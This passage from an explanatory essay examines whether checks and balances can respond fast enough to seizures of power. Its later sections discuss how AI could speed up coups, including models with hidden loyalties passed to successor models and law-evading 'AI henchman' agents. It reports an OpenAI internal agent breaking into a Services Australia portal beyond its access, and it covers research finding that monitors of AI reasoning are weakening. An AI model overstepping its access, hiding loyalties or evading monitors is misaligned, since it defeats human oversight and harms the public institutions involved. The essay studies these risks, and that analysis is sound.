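The 2026 war with Iran tested the clock again. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, and Trump notified Congress on March 2, which set a deadline of May 1, CBS News reported. A ceasefire began on April 7. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Sen. Kelly's office, disputes that claim. On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

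By then the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and on April 19 a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. Just Security notes that the US government itself treats a blockade as an act of war. On the day he sent the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida that the country was in a war. Three days later, American forces destroyed six Iranian military speedboats.

The day before the deadline, the Senate voted 47 to 50 against a resolution to stop the war. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026) observed that the date had not galvanized Republicans. Both chambers passed a war powers resolution in June, after the administration had made public a deal with Iran, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* reported that Trump notified Congress in July that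 military action had restarted. The war was still going on in late September, when senators prepared to vote on another resolution and more Republicans were breaking with the president, according to PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026).

The deadline may still have restrained the administration somewhat, since it felt it had to explain itself and might otherwise have fought on more openly. But in practice, the person who must stop the fighting also decides whether the operation counts as fighting.

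### Automatic penalties from abroad

The African Union's founding treaty provides that governments that take power unconstitutionally "shall not be allowed to participate in the activities of the Union". The ban applies only once the AU's Peace and Security Council finds that an unconstitutional change has occurred. It usually does so within days, although it excused the officers who took power in Chad in 2021. In Zimbabwe in November 2017, soldiers confined President Robert Mugabe to his home and announced on television that this was not a military takeover. Mugabe resigned six days later, and the AU accepted the change without suspending the country.

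The American aid cutoff applies when a country's elected leader is "deposed by military coup d'état or decree". Officials can put off the cutoff by not deciding whether a coup has occurred, as they did over Egypt and Niger, or suspend aid without labeling the event a military coup, as they did over Honduras.

The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was much better designed to avoid deadlock. The Security Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. If a country in the deal complained of serious violations, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, they would "apply in the same manner as they applied before".

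Normally a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the snapback rule, a permanent member could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom filed a complaint in late August 2025. Mishra (2025) reports that the resolution to keep the relief won only four of the nine votes it needed on September 19. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions took effect again 30 days after the complaint, on September 28. Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement for working with nuclear inspectors.

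The rule restored the sanctions on time, but it couldn't make governments apply them. A United Nations summary of the Council's September 26 meeting records the argument that every member state had to comply. Russia and China called the snapback invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions.

An earlier attempt to trigger the snapback failed in August 2020 because countries disputed whether the United States had the right to use it. The United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it had therefore lost that right. Washington announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

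### Honduras's Article 239

Article 239 of Honduras's constitution set an automatic penalty for officials who proposed changing the ban on presidential re-election. They would "cease immediately in the exercise of their respective positions" and be barred from public office for ten years. In June 2009, President Manuel Zelaya was organizing a poll on whether to hold a constitutional convention, despite court orders to stop. His opponents believed he wanted to run again. Soldiers removed him on the morning of the poll.

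Defenders of the coup later argued that Zelaya had already ceased to be president under Article 239. Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, points out that Congress cited numerous articles of the constitution in its decree removing him, but not that one. If Article 239 did apply to Zelaya, he might have stopped being president months earlier, when he first advocated the reform. It was also unclear whether a court or Congress should decide, or how much evidence it would need.

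The U.S. Embassy in Tegucigalpa adds in a confidential cable, *WikiLeaks-Cable from US Government Analyzes Honduras Coup* (2009), that the constitution forbids penalties without a hearing and a conviction. The embassy knew of no instance in which Zelaya had publicly proposed re-election. Other presidents and officials had proposed it since 1982 and kept their jobs. By the defenders' logic, the man who replaced Zelaya should also have left office, because as head of Congress he had considered a bill for a similar vote.

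Article 239 was meant to take effect without anyone deciding to apply it. It had already served as an excuse for removing one president, and it did not stop another from seeking re-election. In 2012, Honduran legislators dismissed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional chamber. In 2015, the judges who replaced them ruled that the article could not be applied, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017.

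### The disqualification of insurrectionists

Section 3 of the US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, bars from office anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection. In 2023, six Colorado voters asked a court to keep Trump off the state's primary ballot because of the attack on the Capitol. The trial judge found that he had engaged in insurrection but that Section 3 did not cover the presidency. Colorado's highest court ruled, four to three, that it did cover the presidency and ordered officials to exclude him.

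The day before Colorado's 2024 primary, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the state court's order to exclude Donald Trump from the ballot (*Trump v. Anderson*). It held that states can't enforce Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment against candidates for federal office. The Court reasoned that one state might require stronger evidence than another, or have no procedure for the question at all, so the same person could be eligible in some states and not in others.

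Five justices went further and held that Congress must pass a law setting out how to determine who is disqualified. They noted that soon after the amendment took effect, a senator had complained that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of it. Congress responded in 1870 by letting federal prosecutors sue to remove them, but later repealed that law.

Three of the other justices objected that the amendment is "self-executing", meaning it needs no further law to take effect, like the two-term limit on presidents. They also found it contradictory that Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to lift a disqualification but, under the majority's view, can prevent one from ever applying by passing no law.

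Both groups had a point. People can easily check whether someone has won two presidential elections, while deciding whether someone is an insurrectionist requires evidence, a standard of proof and a person to apply it. But if only Congress can supply those, a rule meant to work without its approval won't work until it acts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that states couldn't enforce Section 3 and would have left the rest undecided.

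### The case for automatic rules

An automatic rule can return the burden of acting to the leader. When a president seizes a disputed power, opponents have to assemble a majority to take it back. If emergency powers expire after 60 days unless a majority votes to extend them, the president has to assemble that majority instead. In Schelling's example, an army gains the same advantage by burning the bridge behind it, because it can no longer retreat and the enemy has to decide whether to fight.

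Automatic rules can also remove stages of the reaction lag. In the earlier model, a check needed 63 days to respond to a sudden act but had only 41 days from the first sign of it. Suppose those 63 days consisted of three to notice the act, 15 to name it, 25 to agree, 10 to decide and 10 to enforce. A rule that removed agreeing and deciding would cut the lag to 28 days, so the check would succeed. But if a dispute over the trigger doubled the naming time, the lag would be 43 days and the response would come too late.

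A published rule also helps people act at the same time. Officials who know that a president's term ends at noon don't have to ask one another whether it has ended. The vote on the Iran deadline suggests that such a rule works much less well when its trigger is open to argument and most members of the president's party don't want to enforce it.

Finally, a leader may hold back if the consequence seems certain. Evidence for such deterrence is thin, because leaders who decide against seizing power rarely record why. A leader who knows the rule can also plan around it.

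### Objections and replies

An automatic rule can punish someone who has done nothing wrong. If a rule removed a leader after every alarm from the hypothetical detector described earlier, it would remove more than five innocent leaders for each guilty one. The remedy is to reserve severe consequences for reliable triggers. Convening parliament on a false alarm wastes only an afternoon of members' time, so even an unreliable trigger may be good enough for that. Removing an elected president on disputed evidence needs a hearing, even though that is slower.

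A leader or the leader's allies can also take control of whoever certifies the trigger, as Honduras's legislators did for Hernández when they replaced the judges. Several independent certifiers make this harder. Suppose that three bodies each recognize 90 percent of real seizures and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless acts, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Real seizures caught | Harmless acts flagged | Real seizures caught if a leader silences one body |
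|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Any one of three is enough | 99.9% | 27% | 99% |
| Two of three must agree | 97% | 3% | 81% |

Letting any one of three bodies trigger the rule protects it best against capture but produces many false alarms. Requiring two of the three to agree catches more seizures of power than relying on a single body, with fewer false alarms, and still works fairly well after a leader has silenced one of them. The advantage shrinks if the same president appoints all three.

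Leaders can keep their actions just below the threshold that triggers a safeguard, as American presidents did by redefining "hostilities". Drafters can respond by defining the trigger more fully and by adding up separate incidents, though adding them up doesn't help if officials deny that any of them counts. Even if the ceasefire of April 7 had paused the 60-day Iran clock, as Hegseth suggested it might, 36 days would already have passed. If the clock had then resumed when fighting restarted in July, the remaining 24 days would have run out in August at the latest.

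The last objection is that officials may ignore the rule. This risk is greatest when the person a safeguard restrains must also carry it out, as with the war clock. Just Security recommends that Congress also use its control over money, which brings other people into the decision. American officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided risk prosecution. But when Congress let funding lapse in October 2025, Trump had the Pentagon pay soldiers with money meant for research.

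## What AI could speed up in a seizure of power

Seizing power takes many people, and several of the attempts described so far failed because some of those people refused. In South Korea in 2024, the special forces commander told his troops not to enter the Assembly's chamber. Guatemala's army abandoned its president within a week. If AI systems could do the work of people like these, a leader would need to win over fewer people.

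### Three ways to need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let one person or a small group take over a state.

One way AI could speed up a seizure of power is by giving the leader of an institution a loyal workforce. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The head of state could ask for this obedience openly, because commanders have the authority to give orders.

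An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. The company's AI systems could pass the loyalty on to each new generation they help build, and some of those systems could end up in the army. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, because people would have had to do much of the technical work.

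The last is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have AI far better at strategy or hacking than anything their opponents can use. Companies already use some models before the public can. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a famous mathematics problem with an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

All three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to rely on AI for important work. AI has advanced quickly since then, but armies still depend on human soldiers.

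### Why replacing people saves time

Plotters have to approach people one at a time, usually in secret, and anyone they approach may warn the authorities. Suppose each recruit has a 2 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. A plot with five recruits then has about a 10 percent chance of leaking, and a plot with 50 has about a 64 percent chance. Recruiting 50 people at one a day also takes about seven weeks. In the earlier model, replacing most of the recruits with software would shorten *E*, the time during which others can see the act coming.

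People can also slow an act once it has begun. In Seoul, the airspace command held up the army's helicopters for 43 minutes. An automated system that accepted any order from the president would have let them through at once.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that leaders who need human helpers must offer them a justification they can rally behind, which makes it harder to grab power brazenly. A leader whose AI systems simply follow instructions could act without offering one.

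Replacing people with AI could also help the defenders. If thousands of copies of one model ran a ministry, and that model refused unlawful orders, every copy might refuse without guessing what the others would do. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse such orders, but they acknowledge that "unlawful" is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about the law, and a leader could give an AI system false information about events.

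AI systems may not prevent a seizure of power just by refusing to take part. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of an army's AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. A fait accompli depends on others failing to act, so inaction may not be the safe default that designers might assume.

### Planning

The clearest evidence of how much work AI agents can do quickly comes from mathematics. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once solved a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They took 88 hours, and converting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17.

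The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 40 tokens per agent every second for more than three and a half days. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on his own proof, has serious questions about how OpenAI produced its proof so fast. That dispute is about credit and doesn't change the scale of the run.

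The run provides little evidence about political ability. Agents can discard a faulty proof without consequences, but plotters can test a plan for taking over a government only by trying it, and they may go to prison if it fails. They also need facts that nobody has written down, such as what a particular colonel will do under pressure.

OpenAI's staff also steered the work by choosing the problems, moving agents onto the most promising one and passing useful ideas between groups. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A government or a large company could afford that, but a handful of junior officers probably couldn't.

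Faster planning would also speed up a seizure of power only where planning causes the delay. President Yoon's critics had suspected for months that he was preparing martial law, and other people delayed him on the night he declared it.

### Administrative work

A new ruler has to decide quickly which officials to dismiss and which payments to stop. The US government has already used AI to help with similar decisions, though not to seize power. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool to identify contracts the department could cancel.

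ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the instructions given to the model. The tool did not analyze the whole text of each contract, and it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the department canceled some 600. These figures don't give an error rate for the flags, because finding one would require checking them by hand.

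The engineer told ProPublica that nobody canceled a contract "without human review". But many of the department's staff said they couldn't see who made the final decisions, so they would have had trouble objecting to a mistake.

DOGE also used ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums and research, to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. One canceled grant was $349,000 to replace a museum's heating and cooling system (Rogelberg 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*). DOGE staff met the agency's leaders on March 12, 2025. By April 1, according to the news digest Briefly, the agency had canceled $100 million in grants and dismissed 65 percent of its employees.

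The grant cancellations took less than three weeks, and the court ruling came 13 months later. On May 7, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled that DOGE officials had controlled the cancellations without any authority from Congress. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct.

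AI was only one reason for that speed. The agency's acting chair gave up his authority over the cancellations, and DOGE overrode the recommendations of the agency's own leaders, according to the law firm LCW. The software saved the time experts would have spent reading, but DOGE still needed officials to let it decide.

An AI's mistakes are also less of an obstacle to someone who wants to destroy an organization than to someone who wants to run it well. A minister who needs accurate decisions must have people check the AI's work, which takes time. A usurper purging a ministry may not care if a tenth of the people dismissed were loyal, and so could skip the checks. The same error rate would make it much harder to keep hospitals and pensions running afterwards.

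### Cyber operations

AI can already break into computer systems without step-by-step human direction. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. British government testers found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks.

That June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

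Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The last date in the table is calculated from the article's statement that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. | 0 |
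| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it was sent | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the breach. Staff saw the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office eight days after that. OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so keeping records of what agents do is not enough if nobody looks at them in time.

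The Medicare breach did little damage. According to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication that it had accessed personal details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

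A takeover couldn't stay secret for three months, because a new ruler has to tell people whom to obey, but the preparations for it might. Someone who had quietly gained access to government systems could wait for a good moment to use it, and the visible part of the takeover would then be very short.

Breaking into a system also doesn't by itself give an attacker control of a government, because different agencies run different software, defenders can disconnect machines, and officials can go back to telephones and paper. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a future army whose autonomous weapons share flaws, since an attacker who found one could disable or capture many weapons at once.

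### Persuasion

An AI system can hold separate conversations with thousands of people at once and tailor each one to the listener. Davidson told AXRP that recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. But getting an officer to risk a treason charge is different from winning an argument, and experiments can hardly test whether an AI could do it.

Plotters may not need to change anyone's political views if they can convince soldiers that the rest of the military already backs them. In one invented scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support. Radio announcements play a similar role in Naunihal Singh's account of coups.

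An officer who gets false news from a software adviser can't assume, as with a broadcast, that colleagues have heard it too, and might telephone one to check. If the colleague has been told the same thing, the lie becomes more convincing, unless the two realize they are using the same adviser. Officers with several independent sources of advice would be harder to fool.

### Physical force

AI currently saves a plotter the least time in the use of physical force. Soldiers or police still have to surround the parliament and detain the president. Building and moving vehicles and weapons also takes much longer than copying software, which can be done in minutes.

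Davidson and colleagues point out that building a private army today is slow and visible because it takes so many people. They think much more advanced AI could design weapons and run the factories that make them, without human workers who might raise the alarm. Building such an army would still require materials, energy and a lot of construction, which outsiders might notice.

A plotter might not have to replace a whole army with machines. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These groups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. A few automated units could therefore be dangerous long before robots could win a war against human soldiers.

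### Gradual concentration of power

Hadshar thinks AI could concentrate power just as dangerously without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described a future United States that still holds elections. In her scenario, parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose candidates, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and shapes what voters believe.

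Her main reason is that most people's power depends on their work. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. If AI did nearly all valuable work, governments could live on revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

One objection is that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power and would try to prevent it. Hadshar replies that people may not notice in time, may be busy with other crises, or may accept the change because they are getting richer. She said she wouldn't be very concerned about such concentration if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. Her argument therefore depends on AI eventually replacing most human labor, which it has not done.

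Hadshar told Qureshi that, if she had to choose, she would call deliberate attempts to take power more worrying than structural change. But she expects the two to reinforce each other, because citizens who had already lost their economic leverage would find a sudden seizure harder to resist. A gradual shift would also leave courts without a single decree to strike down and legislators without an obvious day to meet.

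## Whether speed alone could outrun every check

The fear that AI could make a seizure of power too fast to stop rests on five premises:

1. AI can complete the decisive steps before any deliberating check responds.
2. Those steps become costly to undo before the response comes.
3. No check works in advance or automatically.
4. The people whose obedience the new ruler needs will obey, or the ruler no longer needs them.
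5. The checks don't become faster themselves.

If all five premises held, every court, legislature and ally would respond too late to matter. The argument depends on all of them, and only the first concerns the speed of the seizure itself.

### Finishing before anyone responds

South Korea's Assembly took 155 minutes to vote against martial law, about as fast as any deliberating body has ever acted, but software can cancel building passes, change passwords and stop payments in seconds. Speed could also help a ruler after the first move. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. A ruler with such systems could revise the plan each time opponents acted, while those opponents were still phoning one another.

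Human plotters already finish before most checks respond. Fujimori's soldiers held Peru's Congress on the first night, and El Salvador's Assembly replaced the constitutional judges within hours. Acting in seconds rather than hours therefore helps only against the quickest checks, such as the National Assembly's vote in Seoul to lift martial law.

Some decisive steps also can't happen in seconds. Vehicles have to reach the parliament, officials have to learn that they have a new ruler, and a decree changes very little until someone has read it.

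### Which acts are costly to undo at once

In the earlier model, acting faster removes warning time, but it doesn't shorten the period afterward in which undoing the act is worthwhile. A plotter who relies on speed therefore needs acts that are hard to undo as soon as they are complete.

| Act | Undoing it an hour later | What would make undoing it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a record | Often impossible | A copy that another institution holds |
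| Taking exclusive control of weapons | May require a fight | Armed forces outside the ruler's control |
| Detaining opponents | Easy for the captors, dangerous for anyone else | Captors who obey a court |
| Freezing bank accounts | Easy if the bank has its records | Bank staff who can act on a court ruling |
| Issuing a decree | Easy while few people have acted on it | An early ruling that it is void |
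| Appointing officials | Easy until they have dismissed staff and signed contracts | An order limiting what they may do |

Detention is unusual because it makes a response both riskier and slower. Captors can threaten their prisoners, as Niger's officers reportedly did, and a legislature whose leaders are in custody takes longer to call a vote. Taking exclusive control of weapons is the most dangerous act in the table because it can protect all the others.

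AI could also make many small acts hard to undo by doing them all at once. If an agency cancels 10,000 contracts in a minute, staff may need months to rebuild the arrangements behind them. Reversing the cancellations legally is easier, since a judge can declare a whole batch void in one ruling, as happened with more than 1,400 humanities grants. Software can even make reversal simpler if it logs every change and the plotter can't delete the log.

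### The five-second pause

Financial markets already have checks that act faster than people can deliberate. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as prices plunged. By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

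At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a cascade of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new opening price, and the market began to recover, almost reaching its earlier level by 3:08 p.m. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders.

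The pause covered only E-minis, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. American stock exchanges had their own circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall. But it required a 10 percent drop and the market fell only 9 percent, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Even a 10 percent drop wouldn't have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

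Exchanges soon added a circuit breaker for individual stocks. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, it halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes its replacement, "limit up-limit down", which the exchanges proposed in April 2011. In 2012, regulators lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to 7 percent.

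Falls of that size stopped trading four times in March 2020. The SEC concluded that the halts worked as designed and didn't appear to do harm, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they calmed the market. In October 1997, prices fell again after the first market-wide halt and triggered a second.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

Every E-mini trade passes through one exchange's computers, so one safeguard can stop them all. A government has no single point where all its actions can be stopped, though a national payment system or a network of military drones comes closer to one. The market safeguard is also triggered by price, which a computer can check, whereas the lawfulness of a government order is often open to dispute.

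A plotter would study any safeguard and try to disable it or stay below its threshold, whereas the selling program was not designed to get around the pause. Market errors are also easier to correct than a night in custody, which nobody can undo. Exchanges canceled nearly 21,000 trades in the weeks after the crash.

A pause also helps only if the people who can repair the damage use it. Once a seizure is complete, a freeze on all activity favors the person who has just taken power.

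Automatic brakes are better suited to particular digital acts that could do great damage if done in bulk. For example, a payroll system could refuse to dismiss more than 2 percent of a ministry's staff in a day unless a second institution confirmed the order. A plotter could then dismiss 1.9 percent a day, which would remove more than half the staff in a month, so the system would have to count the total over a longer period. The limit might also block lawful layoffs, and whoever maintained the software could switch it off.

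### Waiting periods

A law can require a fixed delay between the announcement of an act and its effect. This adds warning time without anyone having to sue or vote. In the earlier model, a check with a 63-day lag had 41 days to respond to a sudden act. A mandatory wait of more than 22 days would let the check succeed. If the act could not be undone once complete, the wait would have to be longer than 62 days.

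Governments need emergency exceptions to any waiting period, and anyone seizing power is likely to declare an emergency. A waiting period can also block a newly elected government from doing what voters asked for. If it applies to every change, it delays the repair of unlawful acts, so the rule should exempt steps that restore the situation before those acts.

Waiting periods are much more useful against surprise than against a leader who keeps winning elections, because that leader can wait. El Salvador used to require two successive legislatures to approve a constitutional amendment, but this didn't stop President Bukele's party, which controlled both. The outgoing Assembly approved the rule's abolition in April 2024, after voters had already elected its successor, and the new Assembly ratified it the following January.

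### Shared control

Control over a dangerous system can require several people to approve the same order. Suppose each custodian has a 20 percent chance of going along with an unlawful order. Each also has a 10 percent chance of failing to approve a lawful one, through error or because nobody can reach them. If their choices are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order blocked |
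|---|---|---|
| The only custodian | 20% | 10% |
| Three of five | 6% | 1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five custodians to approve an order stops more unlawful orders than relying on one custodian, and blocks fewer lawful ones. Requiring all five makes an unlawful order almost impossible but blocks two in five lawful ones, which could be disastrous if the country were under attack. The benefits shrink if one leader appoints all the custodians or if they all rely on the same AI adviser.

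Different people or companies can also control different systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. With several suppliers, one flaw or hidden loyalty is less likely to affect the whole army. But if four suppliers each provided a quarter of an army's machines, one disloyal quarter might be enough for a coup unless the other three were ready to resist. Machines ready to resist might also attack one another by mistake.

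### Speed and obedience

A very fast seizure of power could win obedience through surprise if officers woke to find new people in control of the government and assumed their colleagues had accepted the change.

However, a ruler needs people to keep working for months after they have accepted the new government. Tom Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. Seizing power faster wouldn't have solved that government's problem. Davidson thinks powerful AI might solve it by replacing the people who no longer want to cooperate.

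*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Officials can refuse an order because they think it is wrong or because they fear prison. An "AI henchman", the paper's term for an agent that cares only about its principal (the person it works for), would obey the law only when breaking it might get the principal into trouble. A court could order the principal to keep the agent within the law, but the agent would still look for unlawful methods that didn't expose the principal to punishment.

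A ruler could spend years replacing officials with obedient AI systems and then take power at an ordinary human pace, with hardly anyone left who could refuse.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following" AI agents in high-stakes work. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal but would refuse to follow illegal orders or to carry out legal ones illegally. American law already keeps most convicted felons out of the armed forces, and it could similarly keep AI agents out of powerful government jobs unless their developers had shown that they reliably follow the law.

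Refusing an order takes no longer than giving one, so this check could work at machine speed, before any harm is done. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. The prisoner tries to get a restraining order, but the lawyer can't call back until the next day, and by then the damage is done. The prisoner could probably still win compensation from a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison instead, there might be nobody to sue.

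Governments could also keep AI agents out of such jobs entirely. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is always wise, because agents could improve public services and governments may need them to oversee other AI. Foreign rivals may also adopt them.

The main technical objection is that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods for making AI systems behave as intended frequently fail, even when developers are trying to make the systems law-abiding.

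Deciding what the law requires is also difficult. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss agents that judge an order by predicting what a court would say. This method could work well for routine tax questions. During a seizure of power, there may be no similar case, or the leader may already have replaced the judges. An agent that correctly predicted the new judges' rulings would help the leader. A leader with a legislative majority could also change the law first, and a law-following agent would comply.

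AI agents could also be too strict. The workshop's participants worried about automated enforcement of rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply rigidly. Suppose a governor orders an evacuation during a flood, but the hastily written order cites the wrong statute. A sensible official would carry it out anyway, but an agent might refuse. If thousands of copies of the agent ran the emergency services, all of them might refuse at once.

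Developers could reduce this risk by having an agent send doubtful orders to a human, but refuse any order that would disable a court, a legislature or an election until someone independent of the leader had approved it. Requiring this approval only in the most dangerous cases would avoid slowing routine work, though a leader would still try to choose who gave it.

### Whether anyone can verify the refusal

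*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it power. An agent might still behave well in tests and badly in use, so someone also has to monitor it in use. Commonly, a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute explains that this monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic safeguard if it detects a problem.

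The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could erode. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

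OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It uses two indirect measures, which it calls imperfect.

Monitors can still catch many problems, and can watch actions as well as reasoning. But a system with a hidden loyalty might reveal it only once, at the moment of a takeover. A government that relied on monitoring alone would be trusting a method whose limits researchers poorly understand, by the institute's own account.

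### Whether the checks can speed up

AI could help courts and legislatures too. A legislature could use it to read every decree overnight and flag changes that weaken a check, and judges could use it to compare a new order with earlier law. AI can already do much of this work. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that an OpenAI model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while a later model, o3, earned several A+ grades.

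These tools mainly shorten the stages that involve reading and writing. The table uses the earlier example of a check that had a 63-day lag but had to respond within 41 days.

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 1 |
| Naming | 15 | 3 |
| Agreeing | 25 | 25 |
| Deciding | 10 | 5 |
| Enforcing | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 44 |

The response would still come three days too late, because legislators who disagree about the leader won't agree just because they can read faster. If a clear, shared analysis helped them agree four days sooner, they would respond in time.

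Faster enforcement would help more. If payment systems automatically carried out court orders with a valid digital signature, enforcement could take almost no time instead of ten days, and the total could fall to 34 days. But anyone who stole the court's signing key could issue false orders that took effect just as quickly, and a judge's mistake would take effect before anyone could appeal. Limiting automatic enforcement to orders that freeze an action could reduce both risks. A person would still handle orders to move money or remove someone from office.

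A leader with much better AI than the legislature could move further ahead even as the legislature became faster. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable AI with several independent institutions and building technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive. If legislators relied on an AI model that the president's office controlled, the president could see their plans or influence the advice it gave them.

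### An imagined case in which only speed changes

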